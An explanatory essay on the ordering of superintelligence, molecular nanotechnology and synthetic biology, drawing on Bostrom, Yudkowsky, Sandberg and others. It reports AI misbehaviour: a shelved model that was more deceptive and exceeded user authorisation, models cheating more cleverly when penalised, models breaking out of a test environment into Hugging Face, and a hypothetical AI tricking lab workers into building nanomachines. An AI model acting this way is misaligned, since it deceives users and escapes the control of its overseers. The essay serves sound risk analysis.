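# Should superintelligence come before or after nanotechnology and synthetic biology?

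## The technologies and why their order matters

The order in which dangerous technologies arrive may affect humanity's chance of surviving them. The question is usually whether people should want superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology first, if both are coming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for superintelligence first, because it would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little about the dangers of superintelligence. A rival argument, which Bostrom put in an endnote to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is that facing a lesser danger first might push people into building the institutions they will need for the greater one. A third view is that smarter humans, or working software copies of human brains, should come before any other kind of superintelligence. Synthetic biology comes into the debate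 alongside nanotechnology, as another danger that people might face before or after superintelligence.

### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its makers might give it the wrong goals. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an imagined case in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The control problem is the task of making a superintelligence do what its makers intend.

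Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is the proposed ability to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in 1986. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), a later edition of his book from that year, starts from the ribosome, which strings proteins together in living cells by following genetic instructions. Drexler reasoned that if nature can run a programmable molecular machine, engineers can eventually build tougher and more versatile ones. These machines, which he called assemblers, would bond atoms onto a workpiece a few at a time, in almost any stable pattern, so they could also build more assemblers. Much of what people now sell or study as nanotechnology is something else. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, pointed out in a review of the field that carbon nanotubes,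 for instance, don't let anyone manufacture large objects to a programmed design.

The danger comes largely from the copying. Factories that can make more factories out of common materials could turn out new weapons cheaply, in quantity, and from a very small base. Bostrom's worst case was a machine the size of a bacterium that feeds on organic matter and copies itself until it has eaten the biosphere, and he thought such a machine would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. (Drexler's view, according to Open Philanthropy, is that this "grey goo" could not come about by accident. Somebody would have to design it.)

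Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new or altered organisms and genetic material. The fear is that someone will create, deliberately or accidentally, a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it and kills most of the people it infects. As an example of an accident, Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and instead produced a strain of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. They then published the work in the open literature.

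At their worst, these dangers are all existential risks, meaning that they could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom excluded a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, because after such a catastrophe nobody would be in a position to use the lesson. This is a large part of why people argue about the order of these technologies in advance.

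### Whether anyone can change the order

If all three technologies are possible, perhaps all three will come whatever anyone does. Bostrom (2009) made this idea precise in *The Future of Humanity* with the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In *Superintelligence*, he compared research to pouring sand into a large box, where the sand piles up in different places depending on how you pour but eventually fills the box if you keep pouring.

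The conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or it might depend on a single technology that people never develop. Even if the conjecture is true, people might choose not to use a capability they have.

Scientists often conclude from this sort of thinking that blocking research is futile. They argue that if one government cuts the funding, researchers elsewhere will do the work, and that the more powerful the technology promises to be, the more certain it is that somebody will want it. Bostrom observes in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that hardly anyone raises this objection against an *increase* in funding, though it should apply equally well there, since the work would get done without the extra money. He suspects some self-serving bias, but he also allows that national self-interest could be a reason,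 because if a harmful technology is coming regardless, a country might as well collect the inventor's share of the benefits.

He has two replies to the objection. The first is that research might stop before it has produced every possible technology, since an existential catastrophe would end it. The second is that even if every technology does eventually arrive, it matters when, in what circumstances and who develops it, and funding decisions can affect all three. For example, a government that can't prevent a weapon may still be able to delay it until a defence exists.

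In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives some reasons to think that the order in which technologies arrive could vary a fair amount. Some sequences are fixed, since nobody can build a telescope without clear glass. But many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some, like the semaphore, are known to be possible long before anybody invests in them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. Rockets might also have preceded nuclear weapons, in which case there might have been settlements off the Earth by the time a nuclear war could threaten everyone on it. These thought experiments make it plausible that the order could have been different, but they don't show that anyone at the time could have chosen it.

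Attempts to ban technologies have a mixed record. In Sandberg's survey, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce, and they tend to fail under the opposite conditions. None of the three technologies looks easy to ban by those criteria. Training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but many companies and governments want the result. Biological work can be small-scale and cheap. Bostrom expected the same of nanotechnology, which would need neither rare isotopes nor large plants.

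Even a leaky ban can delay a technology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed such partial measures too quickly in his 2002 paper. Nielsen compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though a determined burglar will get in. One of his examples is ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. A decade's delay may be enough to change which technology arrives first.

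Bostrom's own policy was differential technological development, a term he introduced in 2002. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, relative to each other. In biology this would mean pushing ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it would mean putting defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. When he restated the principle in 2014, he tied it more closely to existential risk, saying it was most worthwhile to slow technologies that raise that risk and speed up those that reduce the risks from nature or other technologies.

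It's harder to apply than it sounds, because people disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen mentions the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Although a shield is defensive, many analysts thought this one would make a nuclear first strike more likely by weakening the other side's ability to retaliate. Superintelligence is also disputed. In 2002 Bostrom counted it among the technologies especially worth promoting, despite its dangers, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree.

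### Order, timing and two kinds of risk

Bostrom points out in note 18 to chapter 14 that hastening superintelligence helps to pre-empt the risk of another technological transition only if it changes the order in which the key technologies arrive. Suppose (the dates are invented) that superintelligence would arrive in 2035 and molecular nanotechnology in 2060. If people hurried and got superintelligence in 2032, it would still come first. They would have had its help with the transition to nanotechnology anyway, so getting it three years earlier would not make that transition safer. If nanotechnology had been due in 2033, the same three years would have reversed the order.

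He refers there to "various milestones" in nanotechnology or synthetic biology. The plural matters because a technology rarely arrives all at once. Synthetic biology already exists, so superintelligence can no longer precede the whole field, but it could still precede a particular capability within it, such as the means for a small group to build a pandemic virus from scratch.

Timing matters as well as order, and Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. The longer humanity remains exposed to asteroids, for example, the greater the chance that a large one hits. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is complete. Creating superintelligence could be a step risk, at least if it happened fast. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and perhaps hardly at all on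 whether the transition took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

So there is a case for hurrying when state risks are high, and for taking time to prepare when the main danger comes from a step. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks to be fairly low. He thought that if technology stayed at its 2014 level, an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and might leave people much better prepared for the steps ahead.

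Nanotechnology doesn't fit neatly into either kind. In 2002 Bostrom described a "period of vulnerability" between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. If he is right, a superintelligence that arrived after nanotechnology could still do some good by shortening that period. Note 18 would then apply only to the danger of the transition itself, not to any danger that remains afterwards.

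### The sequence as of December 2026

The order is much clearer now than it was in 2002 or 2014, with AI far ahead. By December 2026 the best AI systems carry out long programming jobs with little supervision, produce new mathematics at the level of leading specialists, and do a growing share of the AI companies' own research. They do not yet greatly outperform the best human minds in practically every field, so they are not superintelligent as defined here. The methods for controlling them remain imperfect.

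Synthetic biology is also well under way, and AI is speeding it up, possibly for attackers as well as vaccine makers. In 1986 Drexler wrote that the best computer programs could not predict how a long natural protein would fold. AI programs now make such predictions routinely, and biologists use related programs to design proteins that don't exist in nature.

Molecular nanotechnology is far behind both. Nobody has demonstrated it as a general method of manufacturing, and scientists still disagree about whether it is feasible. Drexler expected it to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, a forecast that runs until 2036. Laboratories can now place small groups of atoms, but only slowly. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to place carbon atoms in pairs. The team used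 molecules that stand upright on a surface, each with two carbon atoms at its tip. They lowered a silicon chip towards one of these molecules until the carbon bonded to a prepared site on the chip, then pulled the chip away with the pair attached. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Their largest pattern had nine pairs, or 18 atoms, and they also extended single pairs into chains of four atoms. They did all of this at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C.

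Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from the cryonics community, which has its own hopes for this technology, treats the experiments as significant support for Drexler's claim that chemistry permits such control. But it concludes that they are "not yet molecular manufacturing". The operations happen one at a time, and the error rate is a serious obstacle. At a 93% success rate per step, builders would complete a hundred-step structure correctly less than once in a thousand tries, unless they could find and correct errors along the way.

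AI has started to help here too. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a learning program that controls a microscope to push carbon monoxide molecules into position on a copper surface. The French news site Techno-Science reports in *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* that the system needed about 900 moves and more than 25 hours to arrange 37 molecules. By comparison, Drexler's designs call for each device to perform over a million operations per second.

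Superintelligence will probably come before nanotechnology without anyone arranging it, unless nanotechnology speeds up enormously. Reversing that order would require holding AI back for as long as nanotechnology takes. The order is less settled for synthetic biology, because particular dangerous capabilities could still arrive before or after superintelligence. People still have to decide how fast to take the last steps to superintelligence and what should be in place first, such as a solution to the control problem, better defences against engineered disease, or institutions that can manage a danger of this size.

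## The case for superintelligence first

The argument for facing superintelligence first is short enough to set out in full:

1. People will probably build superintelligence at some point, so they will have to face its dangers whichever technology comes first.
2. A superintelligence would reduce the dangers of molecular nanotechnology.
3. Nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers of superintelligence.
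4. So if superintelligence comes first, people face its dangers and not much else. If nanotechnology comes first, they face the dangers of nanotechnology and then, if they survive, those of superintelligence as well.

This argument doesn't require superintelligence to be safe. Suppose a patient needs two operations, a dangerous one on the heart and a less dangerous one on the kidneys, and a successful heart operation would also clear up the kidney trouble. Having the kidney operation first adds a risk without making the heart operation any safer. This is true however dangerous the heart operation is, because the patient has to have it either way. Bostrom makes the same point in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he says there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

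The patient might reconsider if heart surgery were getting safer every year. Between 2003 and 2014, Bostrom came to put more weight on the possibility that superintelligence would likewise become safer with time.

### From "as soon as possible" to the right order

Yudkowsky (2001) gave an early version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for building "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it has become far more intelligent than they are. He published it through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had helped to found. Yudkowsky thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point". He argued instead that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology by more than success with nanotechnology would reduce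 the risk from AI. This is slightly weaker than premise 3, since it allows nanotechnology to be of some help.

He thought a Friendly AI could be useful without being all-powerful. An AI only about as capable as a person could still work on nanotechnology, focusing on defences and refusing to design weapons. Others might gain influence in politics, where he hoped they would make less biased decisions than humans do. More ambitiously, he imagined a single superintelligence acting as a kind of operating system for the solar system, stepping in whenever anyone tried to harm someone else.

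Bostrom made much the same argument in his 2002 paper on existential risks. The two works cite each other, so it's hard to say who thought of it first. He expected a superintelligence to advise on policy and shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology. He conceded that nanotechnology might help with superintelligence, mainly by making it much easier to scan a human brain and run it as software. This would matter to anyone who wanted the first superintelligence to start out as a human mind.

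Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* set out all the steps of the argument for developing superintelligence first. He gave the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism as an example of a danger that superintelligence could avert. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to minimise the overall risk.

The premises are only about order, so "as soon as possible" doesn't follow from them. Haste makes some sense if nobody knows when nanotechnology will arrive, because each year saved makes superintelligence more likely to arrive first. But hurrying makes it hard to take great care, and Bostrom didn't say in that paper which should take priority. In 2001, Yudkowsky had also recommended an early date, partly for a different reason. He thought that as computers improved, AI would become easier to build but no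 easier to make Friendly, so it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after AI became possible at all.

By 2014 Bostrom had separated the question of order from the question of speed. The case for an early date in *Superintelligence* is that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes and reduce many human-made ones. But Bostrom judged the natural dangers small over the relevant period. If other dangers unrelated to future technology are small too, the date may not matter much, so long as superintelligence comes before things like advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom was giving equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of people who don't exist yet, but a seventy-year-old who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing has a reason to want it soon. He also allowed that delay might be better if the risk from superintelligence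 falls with time.

### Yudkowsky's two questions

Between those two works, Yudkowsky (2008) restated the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. To decide which technology should come first, Yudkowsky proposed asking whether AI helps people deal with nanotechnology and whether nanotechnology helps them deal with AI.

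He answered yes to the first, because people who had succeeded with AI could call on it for help. He answered no to the second, because he couldn't see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier to develop. He also thought the enormous computers it might provide could do harm by making AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. So he greatly preferred that Friendly AI come before nanotechnology, all else being equal.

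By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky argued that people should face AI before any other technology that carries a risk of catastrophe and makes AI neither easier nor harder. Synthetic biology mostly seems to fit this description, since knowing how to build a virus doesn't show anyone how to control a superintelligence. Raising human intelligence is different, because smarter people might be better at making AI Friendly and at handling everything else. But Yudkowsky warned that raising human intelligence may be neither safer nor easier than Friendly AI, and that if one of the two is naturally much easier, people may be unable to make the other come first.

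The test is useful because it sets aside the usual argument over whether AI or nanotechnology is more dangerous. But it's rough, because it can't settle a case in which each technology helps a little with the other. In that case the relative dangers do matter. If superintelligence is by far the greater danger, even a modest reduction in its risk might be worth more than eliminating the risk from nanotechnology.

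### Could humans manage nanotechnology alone?

If people could handle nanotechnology by themselves, they would gain little from a superintelligence's help. People who thought about nanotechnology usually planned to develop defensive shields before offensive weapons. Yudkowsky worried greatly about this plan because a weapon tends to need much less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. No shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion, so countries rely on the threat of retaliation.

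Three examples are too few to establish a general rule, and smallpox is an odd choice, since vaccination eventually eradicated it. In 2001 Yudkowsky himself had left open whether attack or defence would win once technology reached its limits. Still, a temporary advantage for attackers could be enough if the weapons copy themselves and the defenders don't get a second try.

If attack really is that much easier, though, premise 2 requires a more powerful superintelligence than it first seems to. A superintelligence might be unable to shield everybody and would then have to stop people from building the weapons, which takes a lot more power than giving good advice. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2001 about a world with many superintelligences, each running its own community. He thought that sooner or later one of them would turn out to be an aggressor, and this was one of his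 reasons for expecting a single system to take charge of everything. Bostrom expected superintelligence to remove many of the risks of war and technology races, at least if it formed a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* quotes Carl Shulman, who doesn't consider nanotechnology a big extinction risk. Shulman adds that others disagree, and that Yudkowsky often names it as the risk he would work on if he knew that AI was impossible. If Shulman is right, people would gain little by getting superintelligence before nanotechnology, and how well they had prepared for superintelligence would probably matter more.

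### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky's views on order also reflected what he thought people could realistically do. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies by how many people have to go along with them:

- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to get a specific task done.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations, to behave in a particular way.
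- A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if even one person or a small group defects.

He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, and thought majoritarian ones sometimes work but take decades of effort and some luck. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars isn't easy, but it's vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

In this scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one tends to require everybody. So he advised people to work out how far they can speed up or slow down technologies, and then ask which ones they would like to see first within those limits, instead of asking whether a technology should exist.

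Yudkowsky had been harsher in 2001 about proposals to give up AI or nanotechnology entirely. He argued that if humanity were united enough to do that, it could more easily end world hunger, and he wanted to see it give up nuclear weapons first as a test. If some countries ignored a ban, he argued, it would only ensure that one of them, or some faction, developed the technology first. He also thought that people reason badly when they find every existential risk equally unacceptable. They may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk to a plan whose risk is certain to be 20%, even though the first plan ends in catastrophe more than 85% of the time.

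Whether making AI Friendly is itself a local task depends, in Yudkowsky's view, on facts about AI that nobody gets to choose. The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence might be able to wipe out humanity if it were hostile, and to protect humanity from all later AIs if it were Friendly. Then only one team would have to succeed, but it would have to do so on its first try, and before anyone less careful got there. If instead no early AI could do so much damage, and a majority of Friendly AIs could hold off a few hostile ones, researchers could learn from each other's successes, and ordinary laws might be enough. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump in intelligence was more likely than not, and that it was safer to prepare for one, because a strategy that can handle a sharp jump can also handle slower progress.

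Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argues against having a small team build the first Friendly AI, because a group working fast and in secret could not trust its own checking. Cryptography is simpler and much better understood, yet cryptographers have published security proofs for the whole field to examine and still found years later that some assumption was wrong. One commenter replied that a careful team could decline to build anything until it had a real solution, and that if somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. MIRI has moved away from its plan to build Friendly AI with a small team. Dai attributes this mainly to new evidence about how hard the technical problem is.

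Yudkowsky may also have dismissed majoritarian strategies too quickly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how people who feared extinction from AI have historically dismissed or ignored the option of actively slowing it down. If slowing AI is feasible, people have more choice than he supposed, and whether superintelligence should wait for something else becomes a practical question.

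### What the argument takes for granted

Premise 2 is true only of a superintelligence that is under control. Yudkowsky made this explicit in 2008 when he said he wanted *Friendly* AI to come before nanotechnology. People can choose to attempt superintelligence first, but they can't be sure of controlling it. If control fails badly enough, everyone dies, and the dangers of nanotechnology no longer matter. So all the benefit of this order comes from the cases in which control succeeds.

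In 2003, Bostrom gave a reason to think that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. If its top goal were to be friendly, it would not deliberately get rid of that goal, because doing so would make friendly outcomes less likely. He noted that this applies to an AI with a clearly defined top goal, which humans generally lack. It isn't clear that it applies to today's leading AI systems, because their developers shape them through training rather than writing a top goal into them.

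A superintelligence that does exactly what its makers intend could still be bad for everyone else. Bostrom mentioned the risk that the makers would build it to serve only themselves. It might then protect them from other people's nanotechnology and use its own against the rest of humanity.

The superintelligence also has to be powerful enough to act on other dangers. Bostrom thought it plausible that the first one would have no rival, because it would plan better than any human and could invent technologies nobody else had. He expected molecular manufacturing to be among them. In 2008 Yudkowsky sketched how an AI might develop it. The AI works out which proteins would fit together into a simple molecular machine, emails their DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and pays somebody to mix the vials that come back, or tricks them into doing it. That machine then builds better ones. He guessed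 the process might take about a week.

In this picture, nanotechnology would arrive almost immediately after superintelligence, and the order would matter mainly because a superintelligence would be in charge of nanotechnology. This may be too simple. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to solve protein folding would be enough to obtain nanotechnology, with little delay beyond the laboratories' turnaround time. AI programs now predict how proteins fold, but nanotechnology has not followed. A superintelligence could do far more than predict folds, so this is only weak evidence about how quickly it could develop nanotechnology.

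Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more modest claim that a superintelligence could solve some of the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, but that others will come before it does. Some solutions, such as improving slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them beforehand.

Finally, the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it comes. Bostrom questioned this in 2014. He pointed out that people had only recently recognised the control problem and most of the best ideas for solving it were no more than about a decade old. Work on it might make significant progress for several decades, or for a century or more if the problem turned out to be very hard. People might also get better at cooperating across borders and thinking clearly about global risks, though he said the weight to put on this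 depends on how optimistic one is about such trends.

Bostrom thought delaying superintelligence could be worthwhile even though it leaves more time for other catastrophes, especially if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other technologies. The size of that danger made no difference in the simple version of the argument, but if the danger shrinks with time, a larger danger is a stronger reason to wait. Waiting would not necessarily mean that molecular nanotechnology comes first, because it is still far off.

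## The case for a lesser challenge first

The case for superintelligence first depends on premise 3, that nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The footstool argument is an objection to that premise. Nanotechnology might not make a superintelligence any easier to control, but people who had already survived one technology that could destroy humanity might be much better prepared for another.

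Bostrom put this argument in note 5 to chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. He imagined somebody proposing that humanity should confront a less difficult challenge first, such as nanotechnology or synthetic biology. It would then be like a footstool, which people could stand on to reach the level of competence that superintelligence demands. He named three improvements that the lesser challenge might force on people, and they would work in different ways:

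- People might build better institutions. An agency that had learned to inspect nanotechnology factories, for instance, might be able to take on the inspection of data centres.
- Countries might coordinate more closely. Governments that had limited nanotechnology weapons by treaty, and seen the others keep to it, would have more reason to trust each other the next time. This could help even if the inspectors themselves knew nothing about AI.
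- People might think more maturely about global strategy. Voters and politicians would get used to the idea that a technology can threaten everyone at once and that there may be no second try. That needs neither an agency nor a treaty.

Any of these could fail while the others succeeded, and some could reverse. If one country used nanotechnology to gain an advantage over the others, they would learn to distrust it. A narrow escape might also convince people that the warnings had been exaggerated.

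Bostrom added that people might respond more readily to a threat that is "less metaphysically confusing" than superintelligence. He didn't elaborate, but he may have meant that threats from nanotechnology and synthetic biology resemble ones people already know. A machine that eats plants and copies itself is like a pest, and an engineered virus is a kind of virus. To worry about superintelligence, people first have to accept that a computer program could have goals of its own and pursue them against its programmers' wishes. They can argue about that for years without deciding what to do. But if nanotechnology is easier to think about, dealing with it may give people little practice in thinking about something harder.

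Bostrom raised the argument without endorsing it. He wanted to show that putting superintelligence first isn't right by definition, and he said that anyone proposing a different order would have to make the case for each technology separately. For nanotechnology, that would mean looking at its effects on computing, manufacturing, surveillance and the concentration of power, among other things. He left that analysis outside the scope of his book, and his preliminary view remained that superintelligence should come first.

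### Political help and technical help

Yudkowsky answers that nanotechnology does nothing to solve the control problem. This seems right as a claim about engineering, since no one would learn how to give a machine the right goals from a treaty on molecular factories.

The claimed benefit of facing a lesser challenge first is political. A world that had already come through a danger from nanotechnology or synthetic biology might stop a company from switching on a superintelligent system it didn't know how to control, or keep two governments from racing each other to build one.

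How much better politics would help depends on why superintelligence would go wrong. If researchers have found a good method of control, but a company in a hurry skips it because it's slow and expensive, better politics could prevent the disaster. If nobody has found a method, better politics can only give researchers more time to look for one. And if a single careless project anywhere could be fatal, politics would have to be good enough to restrain everybody, which Yudkowsky thought unworkable.

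Elsewhere in chapter 14, while discussing smarter humans, Bostrom distinguishes challenges that people learn to meet through experience from those that require foresight and theory. As an example of the first kind, he imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be to learn to avoid war before the weapon arrived, and the countries of the European Union did something similar after fighting each other for centuries. The control problem seems to be of the second kind, because nobody can practise on a runaway increase in machine intelligence and little in history resembles one. Countries that faced a lesser challenge first might therefore learn not to fight over superintelligence, but still not learn how to control it.

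### The case for waiting

The footstool argument and the plain case for delay both favour a later superintelligence, but only the footstool argument requires a lesser danger to come first. The case for delay rests only on having more time for control research and for social trends that Bostrom thought might be going the right way. An optimist could expect what he called the "sanity level" of humanity to rise over the century, as prejudices recede, schooling and nutrition improve, and more people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities. Humanity might also learn from another hundred years of mistakes.

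Both arguments favor holding back AI, but they differ on nanotechnology. Someone who wants only delay would be glad if nanotechnology never became dangerous in the meantime, while someone who wants a lesser challenge first, as preparation for AI, would let nanotechnology go ahead.

In note 31, Bostrom gives a rule for how long to delay superintelligence. Let *y* be the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from everything else, in percentage points, and *x* the percentage by which one discounts future benefits each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk from superintelligence by more than *x* + *y* points. If everyone's interests count equally, whenever they live, *x* is zero and the cut only has to exceed *y*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *y* is 0.1. People should wait if another year of control research would cut the risk from superintelligence from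 20% to 19%, but stop waiting once another year would cut it only from 5% to 4.95%.

The calculation changes if only people already alive count, because some of them die every year and superintelligence might have saved them. Bostrom imagines a population in which 1% of people die each year and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. Creating it a year sooner might then justify raising the risk to 21%. But most people's own chance of dying in the next year is well below 1%, since deaths fall mainly on the old and frail. A majority would therefore vote to wait a year if that removed the extra percentage point of risk. Each year's majority could vote the same way indefinitely, even though everybody would have liked superintelligence to arrive at some point.

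### Whether safety work is keeping pace

The risk from superintelligence depends on how much people know about controlling it when it arrives, so time alone won't reduce the risk. More time helps most when control research advances faster than research that makes AI more capable. In 2026, there were several signs that control research was falling behind.

In lectures in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and nobody could stop them. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees safety at the company that makes ChatGPT. He put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better than that,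 but still expected the risk to be exceptionally high with realistic policies. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe the existing fixes as promising but partial. For example, when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly.

Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano called any such odds a subjective opinion, and that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. The pace of AI progress is easier to measure. One of his examples was a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI systems did about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

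In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. It also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. This is some evidence that safety work isn't keeping pace, because if it were, a company's newer models shouldn't do worse on such tests. However, this was only one model, the tests caught the problem, and OpenAI held the model back.

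Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had given a broader warning earlier that month. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, also quotes Joe Benton, a safety researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety".

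Some of the people giving these warnings may gain from them. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo as saying that some AI safety groups raise money and that urgency helps them do so, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave it at that. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, which tests AI models, spent weeks going through Anthropic's private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish their results.

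If these people are roughly right, a few more years won't be enough on their own to make superintelligence safe. That doesn't refute the case for delay, though. Bostrom argued that control research would get further if superintelligence came later, and if the research is behind, an extra year is probably worth more. By his rule, a year's delay that took even one percentage point off a risk as large as the one Christiano describes would easily be worthwhile, unless other dangers were far greater than Bostrom thought. Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now and use the time to develop the security and governance they would need to slow down more later.

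It's not clear that anyone will slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, quickly agreed. But The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* points out that the companies are fierce rivals and face Chinese competition, and that antitrust authorities might not let them coordinate.

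### Small catastrophes and early starts

Some people would go further than the footstool argument and welcome a small or medium-sized catastrophe, which they think would act like an inoculation. It would expose civilisation to a survivable form of a threat, and people would then take precautions that also protect them against the existential form. This argument requires some harm, whereas in the footstool argument governments might deal with a new technology before it did any damage.

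Bostrom described this reasoning as callous and didn't endorse it. In a note he extended it, asking whether people should regret small catastrophes in case the vigilance they prompt prevents medium-sized ones that would have taught more. He was presumably joking, but the difficulty is real, because the argument gives no way to tell which size of disaster would be best. People may also overreact to a disaster, as an immune system can to a threat.

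An AI incident tested this argument in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the automation of AI development. Amodei cited the break-in as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slowdown. OpenAI said in September that it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

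So the incident does seem to have done some good, though the response consisted largely of promises. The incident was also only part of the cause. In early June, before the break-in, Anthropic had already called for AI companies to slow or suspend development, and Amodei's other reason was AI's growing ability to improve itself. Still, if AI's own failures can alarm people, a separate technology may not be necessary, and the lessons will be about AI. But the failures may not stay small. Amodei worried that a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

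Drexler had a different plan for getting people to prepare, which was to start the dangerous research early. Bostrom reconstructed his reasoning about nanotechnology from *Engines of Creation*, and Drexler confirmed that the reconstruction was accurate:

1. Nanotechnology carries great risks.
2. People can reduce those risks only by preparing seriously for some time.
3. They won't prepare seriously until large parts of society believe that nanotechnology is coming.
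4. Large parts of society won't believe it until a big research programme is under way.
5. A programme that starts earlier will take longer to succeed, because the technologies it relies on will be less advanced.
6. An early start therefore gives people more time to prepare, and lowers the risk.
7. So the programme should start immediately.

Step 5 is plausible, but it leaves out a drawback of starting early, which is that nanotechnology also arrives sooner. Suppose (again with invented dates) that a programme begun in 2030 would succeed in 2060, and one begun in 2045 would succeed in 2065. The early start gives people thirty years to prepare instead of twenty, but nanotechnology arrives five years sooner. That may be worthwhile if people actually use the thirty years to prepare.

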